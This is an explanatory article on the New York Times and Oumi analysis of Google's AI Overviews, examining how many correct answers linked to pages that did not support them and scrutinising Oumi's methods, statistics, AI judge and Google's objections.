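# Correct answers with unsupportive links in Google's AI Overviews: the New York Times and Oumi analysis

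## AI Overviews, their links, and what makes a correct answer ungrounded

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's Gemini models write and that Google shows, with links to web pages, at or near the top of many search results pages. In April 2026 The New York Times published an analysis of them by Oumi, an AI start-up, which had run a set of short factual questions through Google at the newspaper's request. Oumi compared each overview with the known answer and with the pages it linked to. The overviews were right about nine times in ten. More than half of the right ones, however, linked to websites that did not fully back up what they contained. The Times called such answers "ungrounded" in its article, which also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

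AI Overviews began in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called the Search Generative Experience, and Google launched the feature in the United States under its present name a year later, according to a history by PPC Land, a trade publication on search advertising. By May 2025 it had reached 200 countries. An overview differs from a featured snippet, which Google copies word for word from a single page, and from AI Mode, a conversational interface with its own tab. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending US queries in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7 per cent of all the queries and for 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions.

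### The links

Google presents the links as evidence for the text. *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a Google paper on how the feature works, says that overviews include "links to web content that supports the information presented in the overview". Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns of mistakes and advises users to check overviews by clicking the supporting links and trying other search results.

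Links in AI Overviews come in several forms. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's documentation of November 2026, which lists small link icons within the text, cards that group several sources, and carousels that open to show site names and article titles. Links within the text date from October 2024. In May 2026, Google announced more of them, placed right beside the sentence or bullet point they belong to, and a website preview for desktop users who hover over a link (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). The same update added suggestions for further reading at the end of many answers, which are not evidence for the text above them. Oumi collected its overviews in October 2025 and February 2026, before the May 2026 changes.

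The placement of links affects how easily a reader can check an overview. An icon after a sentence links to the page for that sentence, but when the links appear as a group of cards, the reader has to work out which page goes with which statement. The median overview that Xu and colleagues collected had eight links, and one had 32.

Often a link leads to a particular passage. It does this with a text fragment, which follows the characters `#:~:text=` at the end of a web address and specifies words on the page. The browser opens the page, scrolls to those words and highlights them. For a long passage, the link needs only the first few and last few words, and the browser highlights everything in between. As web.dev's *Boldly link where no one has linked before* explains, anyone can make such a link to any page without help from the page's author. The link stops matching if the author later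 changes the words it specifies.

According to *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account of the analysis, links with text fragments are the most common kind of citation in AI Overviews. For these links, "the source" can mean either the highlighted passage or the whole page. A date missing from the passage may appear three paragraphs further down. Oumi judged support by the passages, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the pages, so the same overview could fail Oumi's check and pass theirs.

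Google's system may also generate a new overview for each search, and the same query can produce a correct answer and, seconds later, a wrong one. Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same query on successive dates in their sample. The wording was identical in 0.06 per cent of cases and the set of links in 0.24 per cent. The average overlap between the two sets of links, counted as shared links divided by all distinct links in both, was 0.157. For comparison, two overviews with eight links each, two of them shared, would have an overlap of 0.143 (2/14). These were trending queries, many of them about sport and running news, so part of the change will reflect events. Even so, "correct" and "ungrounded" describe one overview at one moment, and a reader who repeats a search from the Times article may well see a different one.

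### Correct answers and supported claims

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions with fixed answers. Oumi counted an overview as correct if it gave the expected answer, whatever else it contained, and did not check whether the additional statements were true.

Support is judged claim by claim, where a claim is a single factual statement within an overview. One sentence can contain several. Xu and colleagues give the example of a short overview of the 2026 NFL Draft, covering its dates, venues, timetable and broadcasters, which their software split into thirteen claims. One is that the draft is a three-day event, and another is that ABC will broadcast it. None of the thirteen covers ESPN, which the overview also lists as a broadcaster. A missed claim can't count against an overview, so the splitting affects the result before anyone checks a source.

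A claim is supported if a reader can find it in the cited text or if it clearly follows from that text. Judges can disagree about what clearly follows. For example, one overview put the end of the 2026 Oscars ceremony at around 10:30 p.m. Eastern time. The cited pages included that time only for the 2025 ceremony, along with a typical length of three and a half hours. Xu and colleagues labelled this vague support and counted the claim as supported, though a stricter judge might not have.

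An ungrounded answer, finally, is an overview with at least one claim that its cited sources do not support. Nothing in it need be false. Since correctness and support are separate judgements, there are four combinations:

| | Every claim supported | At least one claim unsupported (ungrounded) |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | The user gets the right answer and can confirm the whole text from the links. | The user gets the right answer, but some of the text, perhaps the answer itself, has no backing in the links. |
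| **Incorrect answer** | The error is in the linked pages, and the overview repeats it. | The error, or something else in the text, has no backing in the links. |

A claim can lack support because none of the cited pages mentions it. In one real example from Xu and colleagues, an overview listed AXS, a ticketing site, as a seller of tickets for the Coachella 2026 music festival. The linked pages mentioned the festival's own site and the reseller StubHub, among others, but not AXS.

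A cited page may also contradict the claim. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, while the cited text described a loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. Or the sources may conflict with one another, as they did over whether Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* belongs to 2023 or 2024. Xu and colleagues label a claim "Omitted" if the cited pages don't address it, "Incorrect" if a cited page contradicts it, and "Ambiguous" if the pages conflict. A claim labeled "Incorrect" may still be true, because the cited page could be the one in error.

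A user who clicks the links needs only one page to find a contradiction. To establish that the linked pages neither support nor contradict the claim, the user has to read all of them, and even then does not know whether the claim is true.

Whether a linked page supports a statement is a separate question from whether the statement is true. Xu and colleagues do not record whether AXS really sold Coachella tickets, and their label would be the same either way. An overview can also be fully supported but false, if it repeats a false claim from the page it links to. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post saying he had won a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship, which he had made up. A day later he searched for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and Google ranked him first because of that win, according to the Miami Herald text.

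Support also doesn't depend on the quality of the source. Germain's post was worthless as evidence but contained the claim, while a first-rate reference work may not mention the detail a user wants to check. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of the cited websites and found it largely independent of whether the claims had support.

### The published cases

The Times illustrated its findings with individual searches, most of which produced wrong answers. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening the next day. According to the Miami Herald text, three links accompanied the answer. One led to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photographs from a visit, with no opening date. Another led to a travel blog, Adventures From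 Elle, which had inexact information about the opening. The third led to the museum's Wikipedia page, which gave both 1986 and 1987.

This answer is incorrect and poorly supported, and it involves both silence and conflict. Whether the claim counts as supported depends on the checking rule. A judge that looked for a single matching sentence would find 1987 on the Wikipedia page and pass the claim. Under the scheme of Xu and colleagues, the conflicting years would make the claim "Ambiguous", which they count as a failure.

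An AI Overview can link to a source with the right information and still give a wrong answer. In response to a search for the year Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview said there was no record of his induction. It linked to the organisation's own website, which contradicted this by listing the cellist among its 165 inductees since 1998. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar error from the Times article. The correct answer was the Little River, which lies to the west of Goldsboro, a city in North Carolina. The overview named the Neuse River, even though Google had located the right tourism site.

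The only example of a correct answer is about Dick Drago, a former baseball pitcher. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that Google gave his correct age at death but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age, the answer counts as correct under Oumi's definition despite the wrong date. Whether it was also ungrounded depends on the linked pages. If they gave only the true date, they contradicted the overview. If at least one gave the same wrong date and none gave the right one, they supported the overview's false claim.

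Neither these cases nor Oumi's own account includes a correct answer whose linked pages neither support nor contradict it. This gap matters because the headline finding most readily suggests this kind of case, and without examples an outsider cannot tell how serious the missing support usually was. The following example is invented.

Suppose someone searches for the year the lighthouse at Port Ellery, an imaginary town, began operating. The overview says that it began operating in 1891, stands 22 metres tall and has had no keeper since 1974. All three claims are true. The only link leads to a page from the town's tourist office, where the highlighted passage gives the height and the visiting hours. The page has no dates anywhere, so a user who follows the link can't check whether the answer is correct.

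Suppose that the passage does include the year 1891. The user can then confirm the answer to their search, and only the keeper's departure lacks a source. The overview is still ungrounded under Oumi's rule, because Webb defines "fully supported" to mean that the cited sources support every claim in the overview. The rule gives no extra weight to the claim that answers the question.

This strictness can be defended. Google's own paper describes overviews as designed to show only information that good web results support, and by that standard an unsupported claim is a failure anywhere in the answer. Users can't tell from the screen that the detail about the keeper is less well founded than the opening year. Oumi's test of correctness also doesn't catch errors in side details, such as the wrong date for Drago's death.

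Whether an overview counts as ungrounded depends heavily on how many claims it contains, because one unsupported claim is enough to make it ungrounded, and adding supported claims cannot reverse that. If each claim has the same chance *p* of being supported, independently of the others, an overview with *n* claims is ungrounded with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.95, that is 14 per cent for an overview with three claims and 46 per cent for one with twelve, the median in the sample of Xu and colleagues. Real claims are not independent, because several of them usually rest on the same page, so these figures are only an illustration.

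"Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked in the Miami Herald text. When the page linked from the Port Ellery overview lacks the year 1891, users can't confirm the year from the links. When the page lacks only the detail about the keeper, users can still confirm the answer to their question by opening the link. Oumi counts both cases as ungrounded.

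## How Oumi checked the links and what it counted

Oumi ran its test twice, in October 2025 and February 2026, and automated nearly all of the work. According to Webb, the software entered each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages behind its links. It then gave this material to two judge models, which are AI models that grade another system's answers. One judged whether the answer was correct, and the other whether the cited passages supported the overview's text. A person then checked a small sample of the verdicts.

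### Questions and searches

OpenAI designed SimpleQA for models that answer without internet access. AI trainers, who write and grade material for AI models, found facts on the web and turned them into questions. According to Ortiz (2026) in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two older OpenAI models, give a false answer. Two rounds of quality checks followed. The questions are therefore harder than the name SimpleQA suggests, and probably more obscure than most of what people look up. An obscure fact may appear on only a handful of pages, so a search engine has fewer pages to link to.

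Oumi had to use the ordinary search page because products like AI Overviews rarely offer outside researchers a programming interface. Maarten Sap, who works on language models at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz this was a good method and "unfortunately, the only option we have".

Google tries to block automated traffic, and Playwright, the standard tool for controlling a browser from a program, sets off a bot check. Oumi therefore used Patchright, a modified version without the traces that reveal automation. For each question, Patchright opened a browser, ran the search, expanded the overview, took a screenshot and recorded the addresses of the links. If no overview appeared, or a linked page failed to load, the software waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. These retries enlarged the sample, but they also mean the test can't show how often a person who searches once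 would see an overview.

A text-recognition model then converted the screenshot into text. Webb found this more robust than other extraction methods. A misread digit at this stage could make a correct year wrong, and Webb gives no error rate for the step.

### Only overviews with locatable fragments

Next, Patchright downloaded the linked pages and the software searched them for the text fragments, the passages that the links highlight. Some links in AI Overviews have no fragment and lead to a whole web page or to a file in another format, such as a PDF. Oumi kept an overview only if every link had a text fragment and the software could find each fragment on its page. If the invented Port Ellery overview had also linked to a PDF of the lighthouse's opening hours, Oumi would have dropped it, no matter how well the passage behind the first link supported the text.

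Oumi used the filter to identify exactly which words Google had presented as the source. It assumed that Gemini had written each overview from these passages and the pages' titles and addresses. Webb concedes that Gemini may also have used other text on the same pages, or sources that the overview doesn't link to.

In February 2026, 1,609 of the 4,326 questions (37 per cent) produced an overview that passed the filter. Webb does not say how many of the other 2,717 had no overview, how many had pages that would not load and how many had links without a usable fragment. Xu and colleagues saw overviews for 64.7 per cent of the questions in their own sample. At that rate, SimpleQA would produce about 2,800 overviews, and the filter would have removed nearly 1,200 of them. This is only a guess, because Xu and colleagues' trending questions are very different from SimpleQA's and Oumi retried failed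 searches.

The size of the loss is easy to miss in the press coverage. According to the Miami Herald text, Oumi's analysis "focused on 4,326 Google searches" in both rounds, and The Decoder repeats the number. A reader would naturally assume that Oumi graded that many answers.

Overviews with few links are also more likely to pass the filter. Suppose that each link independently has a 90 per cent chance of having a fragment that the software can find. An overview with three links then has a 73 per cent chance of passing (0.9³), and one with eight links has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸). Eight was the median number of links in the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected. It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers Oumi's result. An overview with few links has less source text that could support it, but it is probably also shorter, with fewer claims that could turn out to be unsupported.

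### The two judges and the hand check

GPT-5, an OpenAI model, judged correctness by comparing the overview with SimpleQA's expected answer, so it didn't have to rely on facts from its training.

Support is harder to judge, and Oumi used its own model for this. In April 2025, the company released HallOumi, which checks claims against a source text. For the AI Overviews test, it used HallOumi++, a more accurate successor that it had not released publicly. Webb calls a claim a hallucination if the material given to the model does not support it, even if the claim is true.

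HallOumi++ can give a claim more specific labels than "supported" and "unsupported", such as "inferred", "embellishment", "common knowledge" and "lie". Webb does not explain how Oumi sorted these labels into the two groups it counted. The sorting could matter a good deal for common knowledge. For example, if an overview about the Bob Marley Museum mentions that Kingston is the capital of Jamaica, a fact few users would want a source for, and none of the highlighted passages mentions it, the whole overview is ungrounded under a strict count.

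It is also unclear what Oumi counted as one claim. Webb describes checking each sentence, but the results are given in claims. The February overviews contained 4,876 claims, about three per overview, compared with a median of twelve in the sample of Xu and colleagues. Although short factual questions may get shorter overviews, and the filter may have removed some of the long ones, a gap this wide suggests that Oumi's claims were whole sentences, or close to it. If so, a sentence with a name, a date and a place would count as one claim, and one unsupported detail could be enough to fail it.

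HallOumi++ seems to have checked each claim against all of the overview's cited passages together. Webb writes of support from "the cited sources", not from the link beside a sentence. If so, an overview could pass even if its links were beside the wrong sentences, as long as the supporting passages were among those cited.

Finally, someone at Oumi checked a sample of the verdicts by hand. On 25 correct overviews, HallOumi++ made no false positive judgements and about 3 per cent false negatives. Three per cent of 25 is less than one, so Webb was presumably counting claims rather than overviews. At three claims per overview, that is about two mistakes. Oumi used the error rates in a statistical model to estimate the uncertainty in its results. Webb reports "high confidence" but gives neither the model nor the resulting ranges. A sample of 25 is small for validating a model that assessed 1,609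 overviews. Google has also objected to using one AI model to grade another.

### The results for February 2026

Webb gives the number of correct overviews with and without full support. The number of incorrect ones follows by subtraction.

| Overviews in February 2026 | Number | Share of all 1,609 | Share of the 1,472 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 630 | 39% | 43% |
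| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 842 | 52% | 57% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% | – |

The finding that more than half of the correct answers were ungrounded comes from the last column: 842 divided by 1,472 is 57.2 per cent. Another set of questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different share. The usual formula for the 95 per cent sampling interval, a range that should contain the true share in 95 out of 100 such samples, gives

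0.572 ± 1.96 × √(0.572 × 0.428 / 1,472) = 0.572 ± 0.025,

or about 55 to 60 per cent. The interval covers only the luck of the draw in the questions. It takes no account of the judge's mistakes or of the overviews that the filter removed.

"More than half" would be wrong only if HallOumi++ had made a fairly large number of mistakes. The share would fall to exactly half if 106 of the 842 overviews counted as ungrounded, about one in eight, were in fact fully supported and HallOumi++ had missed no unsupported claims elsewhere.

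Webb calls an overview "trustworthy" if it is both correct and fully supported. By this definition, 39 per cent of the overviews were trustworthy and 61 per cent were not, but the title of Webb's post gives the untrustworthy share as 50 per cent. That figure is closer to the 52 per cent that were correct but contained an unsupported claim.

Counting by claim makes the problem look smaller. The cited passages supported 67 per cent of the 4,876 claims. Going by the rounded percentages in Webb, they supported about 68 per cent of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones. But they fully supported only 43 per cent of the correct overviews.

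Unsupported claims in correct overviews made up 29 per cent of all claims, or roughly 1,400. That is about 1.7 for each of the 842 correct but ungrounded overviews. The average overview had only three claims, so a substantial part of the typical ungrounded answer lacked backing. Webb does not report how often the unsupported part included the answer to the question, so the 842 could include a few such cases or a great many.

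If each claim in a correct overview independently had a 68 per cent chance of support, about 69 per cent of overviews with three claims would be ungrounded. The actual share was 57 per cent, probably because unsupported claims were concentrated in some overviews, although differences in length would also lower the share.

The test also produced the most widely repeated number from the Times article, which is about wrong answers, not links. According to the Miami Herald text, Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so an accuracy of nine in ten means tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9 per cent of that is about 51 million. The calculation works only if every search produces an overview, and Ortiz points out that many don't. If overviews appeared for 13.7 per cent of searches, as they did for the trending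 queries of Xu and colleagues, there would be about seven million wrong answers an hour. That estimate still applies an error rate from deliberately difficult questions to all kinds of searches.

### The percentages in the Times and in Oumi's account

The Times reported a rise in ungrounded answers between the two rounds. In the Miami Herald text, 37 per cent of correct answers were ungrounded in October, with Gemini 2, and 56 per cent in February, with Gemini 3. The 56 per cent figure does not match the full February results, in which ungrounded correct answers made up 57 per cent of correct answers, or 52 per cent of all overviews.

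Both numbers appear in Webb, but as shares of *all* overviews. Oumi compared the two models on the 158 questions for which it had usable overviews and citations in both rounds. In this set, 37 per cent of overviews in the first round and 56 per cent in the second were correct but contained an unsupported claim. Since some overviews were incorrect, the shares among correct answers are higher, at 37/89 (about 42 per cent) and 56/94 (about 60 per cent).

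| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Miami Herald: ungrounded, as a share of correct answers | 37% | 56% |
| Webb, 158 paired questions: correct | 89% | 94% |
| Correct and fully supported, as a share of all overviews | 52% | 38% |
| Correct but ungrounded, as a share of all overviews | 37% | 56% |
| Correct but ungrounded, as a share of correct answers (recalculated) | 42% | 60% |

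The Times most likely took its figures from the paired set and described shares of all overviews as shares of correct answers. This is an inference, because neither the article nor Webb's post explains the match. The 56 per cent could instead come from an earlier version of the full February count that Oumi later revised by one percentage point, and the 37 per cent from the full October round, for which Webb gives no breakdown. In that case, both matches with the paired set would be coincidences.

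This makes little difference to the main finding. The Times reported that 56 per cent of correct answers in February were ungrounded, compared with 57 per cent in the full set and 60 per cent in the paired set. If the Times did mix up the two kinds of share, it slightly understated how many correct answers were ungrounded.

The evidence for the rise is weaker, because it comes from only 158 questions, fewer than 4 per cent of SimpleQA. The recalculated share rose by 18 percentage points, from 42 to 60 per cent. Treating the two rounds as separate samples of about 140 and 148 correct answers gives a rough 95 per cent interval of 7 to 29 points, so the deterioration in the links could be anywhere from modest to severe.

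The samples are not really separate, since the same questions appear in both. An exact interval would require the number of questions that moved from supported to ungrounded and the number that moved the other way, which Webb does not give. The share of all 158 overviews that were correct but ungrounded rose by 19 points, or about 30 questions. The interval around that rise would be widest if no question had a correct but ungrounded overview in both rounds, and it would then run from about 4 to 34 points. Even then, chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to account for the whole rise, but the size of the rise remains very uncertain.

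The paired set provides less evidence about accuracy. Accuracy rose from 89 to 94 per cent, a difference of about eight questions, and the interval for that increase includes zero when the rounds are treated as separate samples. The better-known increase, from 85 to 91 per cent, comes from comparing the full rounds, which used different sets of questions.

The October round may also have been much smaller than the February one. Only 158 of the 1,609 questions with a usable overview in February, about 10 per cent, also had one in October. If the same share of all SimpleQA questions had a usable overview in October, that round contained only about 425 questions. Fewer links may have had text fragments in October, or Oumi's software may have been worse at finding them. Either way, the 158 questions are an unusual selection, because their overviews met a strict condition twice, four months apart.

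"Gemini 2" and "Gemini 3" are also imprecise names for what Oumi compared. According to the Miami Herald text, Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions in October, so another model may have written some of the overviews. Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* explains that Google began sending the hardest questions to Gemini 3 in November 2025 and then made it the default for everyone. 9to5Google (2026) reported the change of default on 27 January 2026, shortly before Oumi's second round. According to The Decoder, Search was probably running Flash, a less capable version of Gemini 3, at the time. The web pages, Google's choice of links and the length of the overviews may also have changed between the rounds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the model.

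### Facebook and Reddit

Oumi also counted which websites the overviews cited. Among 5,380 sources, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth, according to the Miami Herald text. The text does not identify the first and third. It also does not specify whether the 5,380 sources came from one round or both, or whether Oumi counted them before or after applying the filter. If they all came from the 1,609 February overviews, the average overview had 3.3 sources, which would fit a filter that favours overviews with few links.

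The Times presented the ranking as part of a pattern of flawed sources and gave the Bob Marley answer, which linked to a Facebook page, as the example. The ranking alone doesn't show that the sources were flawed, because a museum's own Facebook page may be the best available source for its opening hours, and a Reddit post may quote a newspaper word for word. Oumi has not published the share of claims that Facebook or Reddit passages failed to support, which would be the relevant comparison.

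Overviews cited Facebook 5 per cent of the time when they were correct and 7 per cent of the time when they were incorrect. If these are shares of the February overviews, 7 per cent is about ten of the 137 incorrect ones. The two-point difference has a margin of error of more than four points either way, so it is not evidence that overviews with Facebook links are wrong more often.

### Newer models and later tests

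Google has changed the models in Search several times since February, mostly in the conversational AI Mode. At its developer conference in May, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default there (Google, *100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026). When the trade publication Search Engine Journal reported that change, the only model change it mentioned for AI Overviews was the January switch to Gemini 3. Paying subscribers could use Gemini 3.7 Flash in AI Mode from August (Schwartz, *Gemini 3.7 Flash rolling out in Google Search*, 2026) and Gemini 3.8 Flash from September (Southern, *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode*, 2026).

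On 12 November 2026, Google brought Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search worldwide (Stein, 2026, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). The model became the default in AI Mode for all users, and Google also uses it for the hardest AI Overview questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). It is unclear which model now writes the overviews for easier questions. It is also hard to guess whether SimpleQA questions would count as easy or hard, since they are short and simple in form but ask for facts that models tend to get wrong.

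Nobody appears to have repeated Oumi's test on the newer models. Oumi's *Newsroom*, a list of the company's announcements and press coverage up to November 2026, has no entry for a third round. Other researchers have since checked AI Overviews against their sources. Xu and colleagues used trending queries, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) audits overviews on medical questions. Both studies used different questions from Oumi's and different rules for what counts as support, so neither can show whether the share of ungrounded answers has changed since February.

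## Tests of the AI judge and Google's objections

The finding that 57 per cent of correct overviews were ungrounded depends on the classifications of one model, HallOumi++. Such a model can miss unsupported claims, which would make Oumi's figure too low. It can also label supported claims as unsupported, and enough of these false alarms would mean that most correct overviews were in fact fully supported.

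### How the model checks a claim

The first version of HallOumi is a language model built only to judge whether a given text supports a given statement. According to Oumi's description of the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it takes as input the source text, the request that prompted the answer, and the answer, with the source and answer split into numbered sentences. For each sentence of the answer, HallOumi returns a label ("supported" or "unsupported"), a confidence score, the relevant source sentences, and a written explanation.

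In the invented Port Ellery case, the source would be the highlighted passage, which has one sentence on the lighthouse's height and one on visiting hours. Suppose the overview gives the opening year, the height and the date of the keeper's departure in a single sentence. HallOumi should cite the passage's first sentence as evidence for the height, explain that the passage gives neither date, and label the whole overview sentence unsupported. Because HallOumi labels whole sentences, the 4,876 claims in Oumi's February results are more likely to have been sentences.

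Users can choose how strict to be by setting a cut-off for the confidence score. A stricter cut-off catches more unsupported claims but also wrongly flags more supported ones. Webb does not give the cut-off that Oumi used for the overviews.

Oumi built HallOumi from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and trained it partly on examples generated by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. In its April release, Oumi (2025) says that the model treats every statement as a claim and makes no assumptions when judging support.

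### HallOumi's benchmark scores

Oumi considered the existing tests for such models unreliable because many examples lacked context or had wrong labels, so it made its own. The Oumi Groundedness Benchmark has 2,089 items, each with a document, an AI-written response and a label. Llama 3.1 405B produced the labels, with some human involvement. A linguistic expert then labelled a sample of 760 claims and agreed with the benchmark on 94.5 per cent of them, so even a perfect checker would probably score no more than about 95 per cent.

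HallOumi's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported items and its accuracy on unsupported items, was 74.8 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of the general-purpose models in the comparison, scored 67.3 per cent, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 52.9 per cent.

HallOumi may have had an advantage because the same large Llama model helped make both its training data and the benchmark's labels. But that Llama model itself scored only 58.7 per cent, so the human involvement or the example in the labelling prompt must have changed the labels considerably.

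A balanced accuracy of about 75 per cent is compatible with very different shares of unsupported claims in AI Overviews, depending on which mistakes the model makes. HallOumi++ classified about 32 per cent of the claims in correct overviews as unsupported. If it wrongly flagged 25 per cent of supported claims and missed 25 per cent of unsupported ones, the true share would be 14 per cent. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of supported claims and missed 45 per cent of unsupported ones, the true share would be 54 per cent.

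Oumi's other published score, macro F1, is a clue to whether HallOumi's mistakes were mostly false alarms or misses. F1 combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and macro F1 averages F1 over the two labels. On a benchmark with 20 per cent unsupported items, the model with many false alarms would have a macro F1 of about 69 per cent, and the model with many misses about 77 per cent. HallOumi scored 77.2 per cent. If unsupported items were a minority in the benchmark, HallOumi's mistakes were mostly misses, but the release does not give the proportion of unsupported items.

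All of these results are for the older model, which was tested on whole documents of many kinds. The passages behind overview links are short, which should make checking easier. Webb gives no benchmark scores for HallOumi++.

### The finer labels

The result also depends on which of HallOumi++'s finer labels Oumi counted as unsupported. It would be harsh to count claims labeled "inferred" or "embellishment", as it would be for "common knowledge". An inferred claim could be a person's age at death when the source gives only the dates of birth and death. An embellishment could be the word "iconic" before a museum's name.

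If Oumi did count these milder labels, and they were the only problem in one in eight of the ungrounded overviews, ungrounded overviews would no longer be a majority without them. If Oumi instead counted inferences and common knowledge as supported, the 57 per cent figure is already lenient. A breakdown of the roughly 1,400 unsupported claims by label would show whether Oumi counted the milder ones, and HallOumi++ must have produced the data for this breakdown.

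### The hand check

The only published evidence on HallOumi++'s mistakes is the hand check of 25 correct overviews. Webb reports zero false positives and 3 per cent false negatives, but does not define these terms. For a model that detects hallucinations, a "positive" normally means a claim that it flags. In that case, the model raised no false alarms, and the false negatives were unsupported claims that it failed to flag. But Webb might mean by "positive" that a claim is supported, and then the 3 per cent would be false alarms.

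It is also unclear which models the person checked. Webb names GPT-5 as the judge of correctness when describing the experiment, but GPT-4 when describing the hand check, where Webb also writes "HallOumi" instead of "HallOumi++". These may be slips. The person also reviewed verdicts the models had already given, and may have been inclined to agree with plausible ones. Labeling the claims without seeing the models' output would have been safer.

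Even on the favourable reading, finding no mistakes in a sample of 25 does not rule out a fair number in the full set. If the model raised a false alarm on 11 per cent of overviews, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). The check is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 11 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level.

To correct the headline figure, let *f* be the share of fully supported overviews that HallOumi++ wrongly counts as ungrounded, and *t* the true share of ungrounded ones. If there are no misses, the observed share is *t* + (1 − *t*)*f*, and so

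*t* = (0.572 − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

With *f* at 11 per cent, *t* is about 52 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent when *f* is about 14 per cent.

The limit of 11 per cent is too low, because only a fully supported overview can be wrongly counted as ungrounded. If the sample resembled the full set, about 11 of the 25 overviews were fully supported. Zero false alarms in 11 overviews is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 24 per cent.

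Even a small error rate for individual claims also produces a higher error rate when Oumi counts whole answers. If HallOumi++ wrongly flags 3 per cent of supported claims, and the mistakes are independent, it will wrongly fail 9 per cent of fully supported overviews with three claims (1 − 0.97³) and 31 per cent of those with twelve.

| Assumption about HallOumi++ (no misses) | Fully supported overviews wrongly counted as ungrounded | Corrected share of correct overviews that are ungrounded |
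|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 0% | 57% |
| False alarms on 3% of supported claims, three claims per overview | 9% | 53% |
| Upper limit from none in 25 overviews | 11% | 52% |
| False alarms on 5% of supported claims, three claims per overview | 14% | 50% |
| Upper limit from none in 11 fully supported overviews | 24% | 44% |

The last row is a worst case, and there is no evidence that HallOumi++ was that inaccurate. Misses would make the true share higher than the measured one. If HallOumi++ overlooked 3 per cent of the ungrounded overviews and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 59 per cent. The best estimate is still that most correct overviews were ungrounded, but the hand check was too small to be sure. Finding no false alarms among about 20 fully supported overviews would have ruled out the critical false-alarm rate of 14 per cent. Oumi could have expected to find 20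 such overviews by checking about 47 correct ones instead of 25.

### Objection 1: one AI grades another

Google told Ortiz that the study "uses one AI to grade another", which could introduce errors. Webb replies that all measurements have some uncertainty, that Oumi estimated the uncertainty in its own by hand, and that using AI judges is standard practice, including at Google.

Webb is right about Google. Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade Gemini and its competitors in *SimpleQA Verified*. Google also sells a claim checker to companies that build their own AI search tools. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, customers submit an answer and a set of reference texts, and the software returns a score from 0 to 1, with citations for each supported claim.

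Google's rule for a single claim is as strict as Oumi's appears to be. The software treats each sentence as one claim, and a partly supported sentence counts as ungrounded. In one of Google's examples, the reference texts describe the film *Titanic*, and the answer says "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". Winslet was in the film but Pitt wasn't, so the sentence gets no citation. The whole answer, which also correctly names the director, scores 0.54, whereas Oumi would count it as ungrounded. Google's software also exempts sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Here is what I found". Webb doesn't mention whether HallOumi++ does the same.

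Google's use of AI judges doesn't make this one accurate, however. The objection is weak against the accuracy figures, because comparing an overview with a known answer is fairly easy. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, read 300 answers that ChatGPT had graded and disagreed with two of the grades. Haas and colleagues did find that such a grader is inconsistent on some types of answers, including correct answers with extra information, which are common in AI Overviews. Judging whether a link supports an answer is harder, and there the objection is serious, because Oumi's evidence that its judge can do this consists of the hand check and an older model's scores.

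### Objection 2: SimpleQA contains wrong answers

Google also called SimpleQA "an old benchmark that is known for being full of errors". OpenAI's own estimate of the benchmark's error rate is about 3 per cent. Wei and colleagues arrived at this figure by having a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The grader was wrong in 15 of these cases, and in 13 the trainer had misread a source or answered incompletely. The other 28 were due to flaws in the questions. Some were ambiguous, for example about whether a distance between cities was by road or by air, and reputable sources disagreed on the answers to others.

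Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to make SimpleQA Verified, the version that Google prefers. They removed questions that shared a source, closely resembled one another, or relied on websites that restrict the use of their content for AI. They also balanced the topics and types of answer. Of the 1,218 questions left at that point, they dropped 145 (12 per cent) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted.

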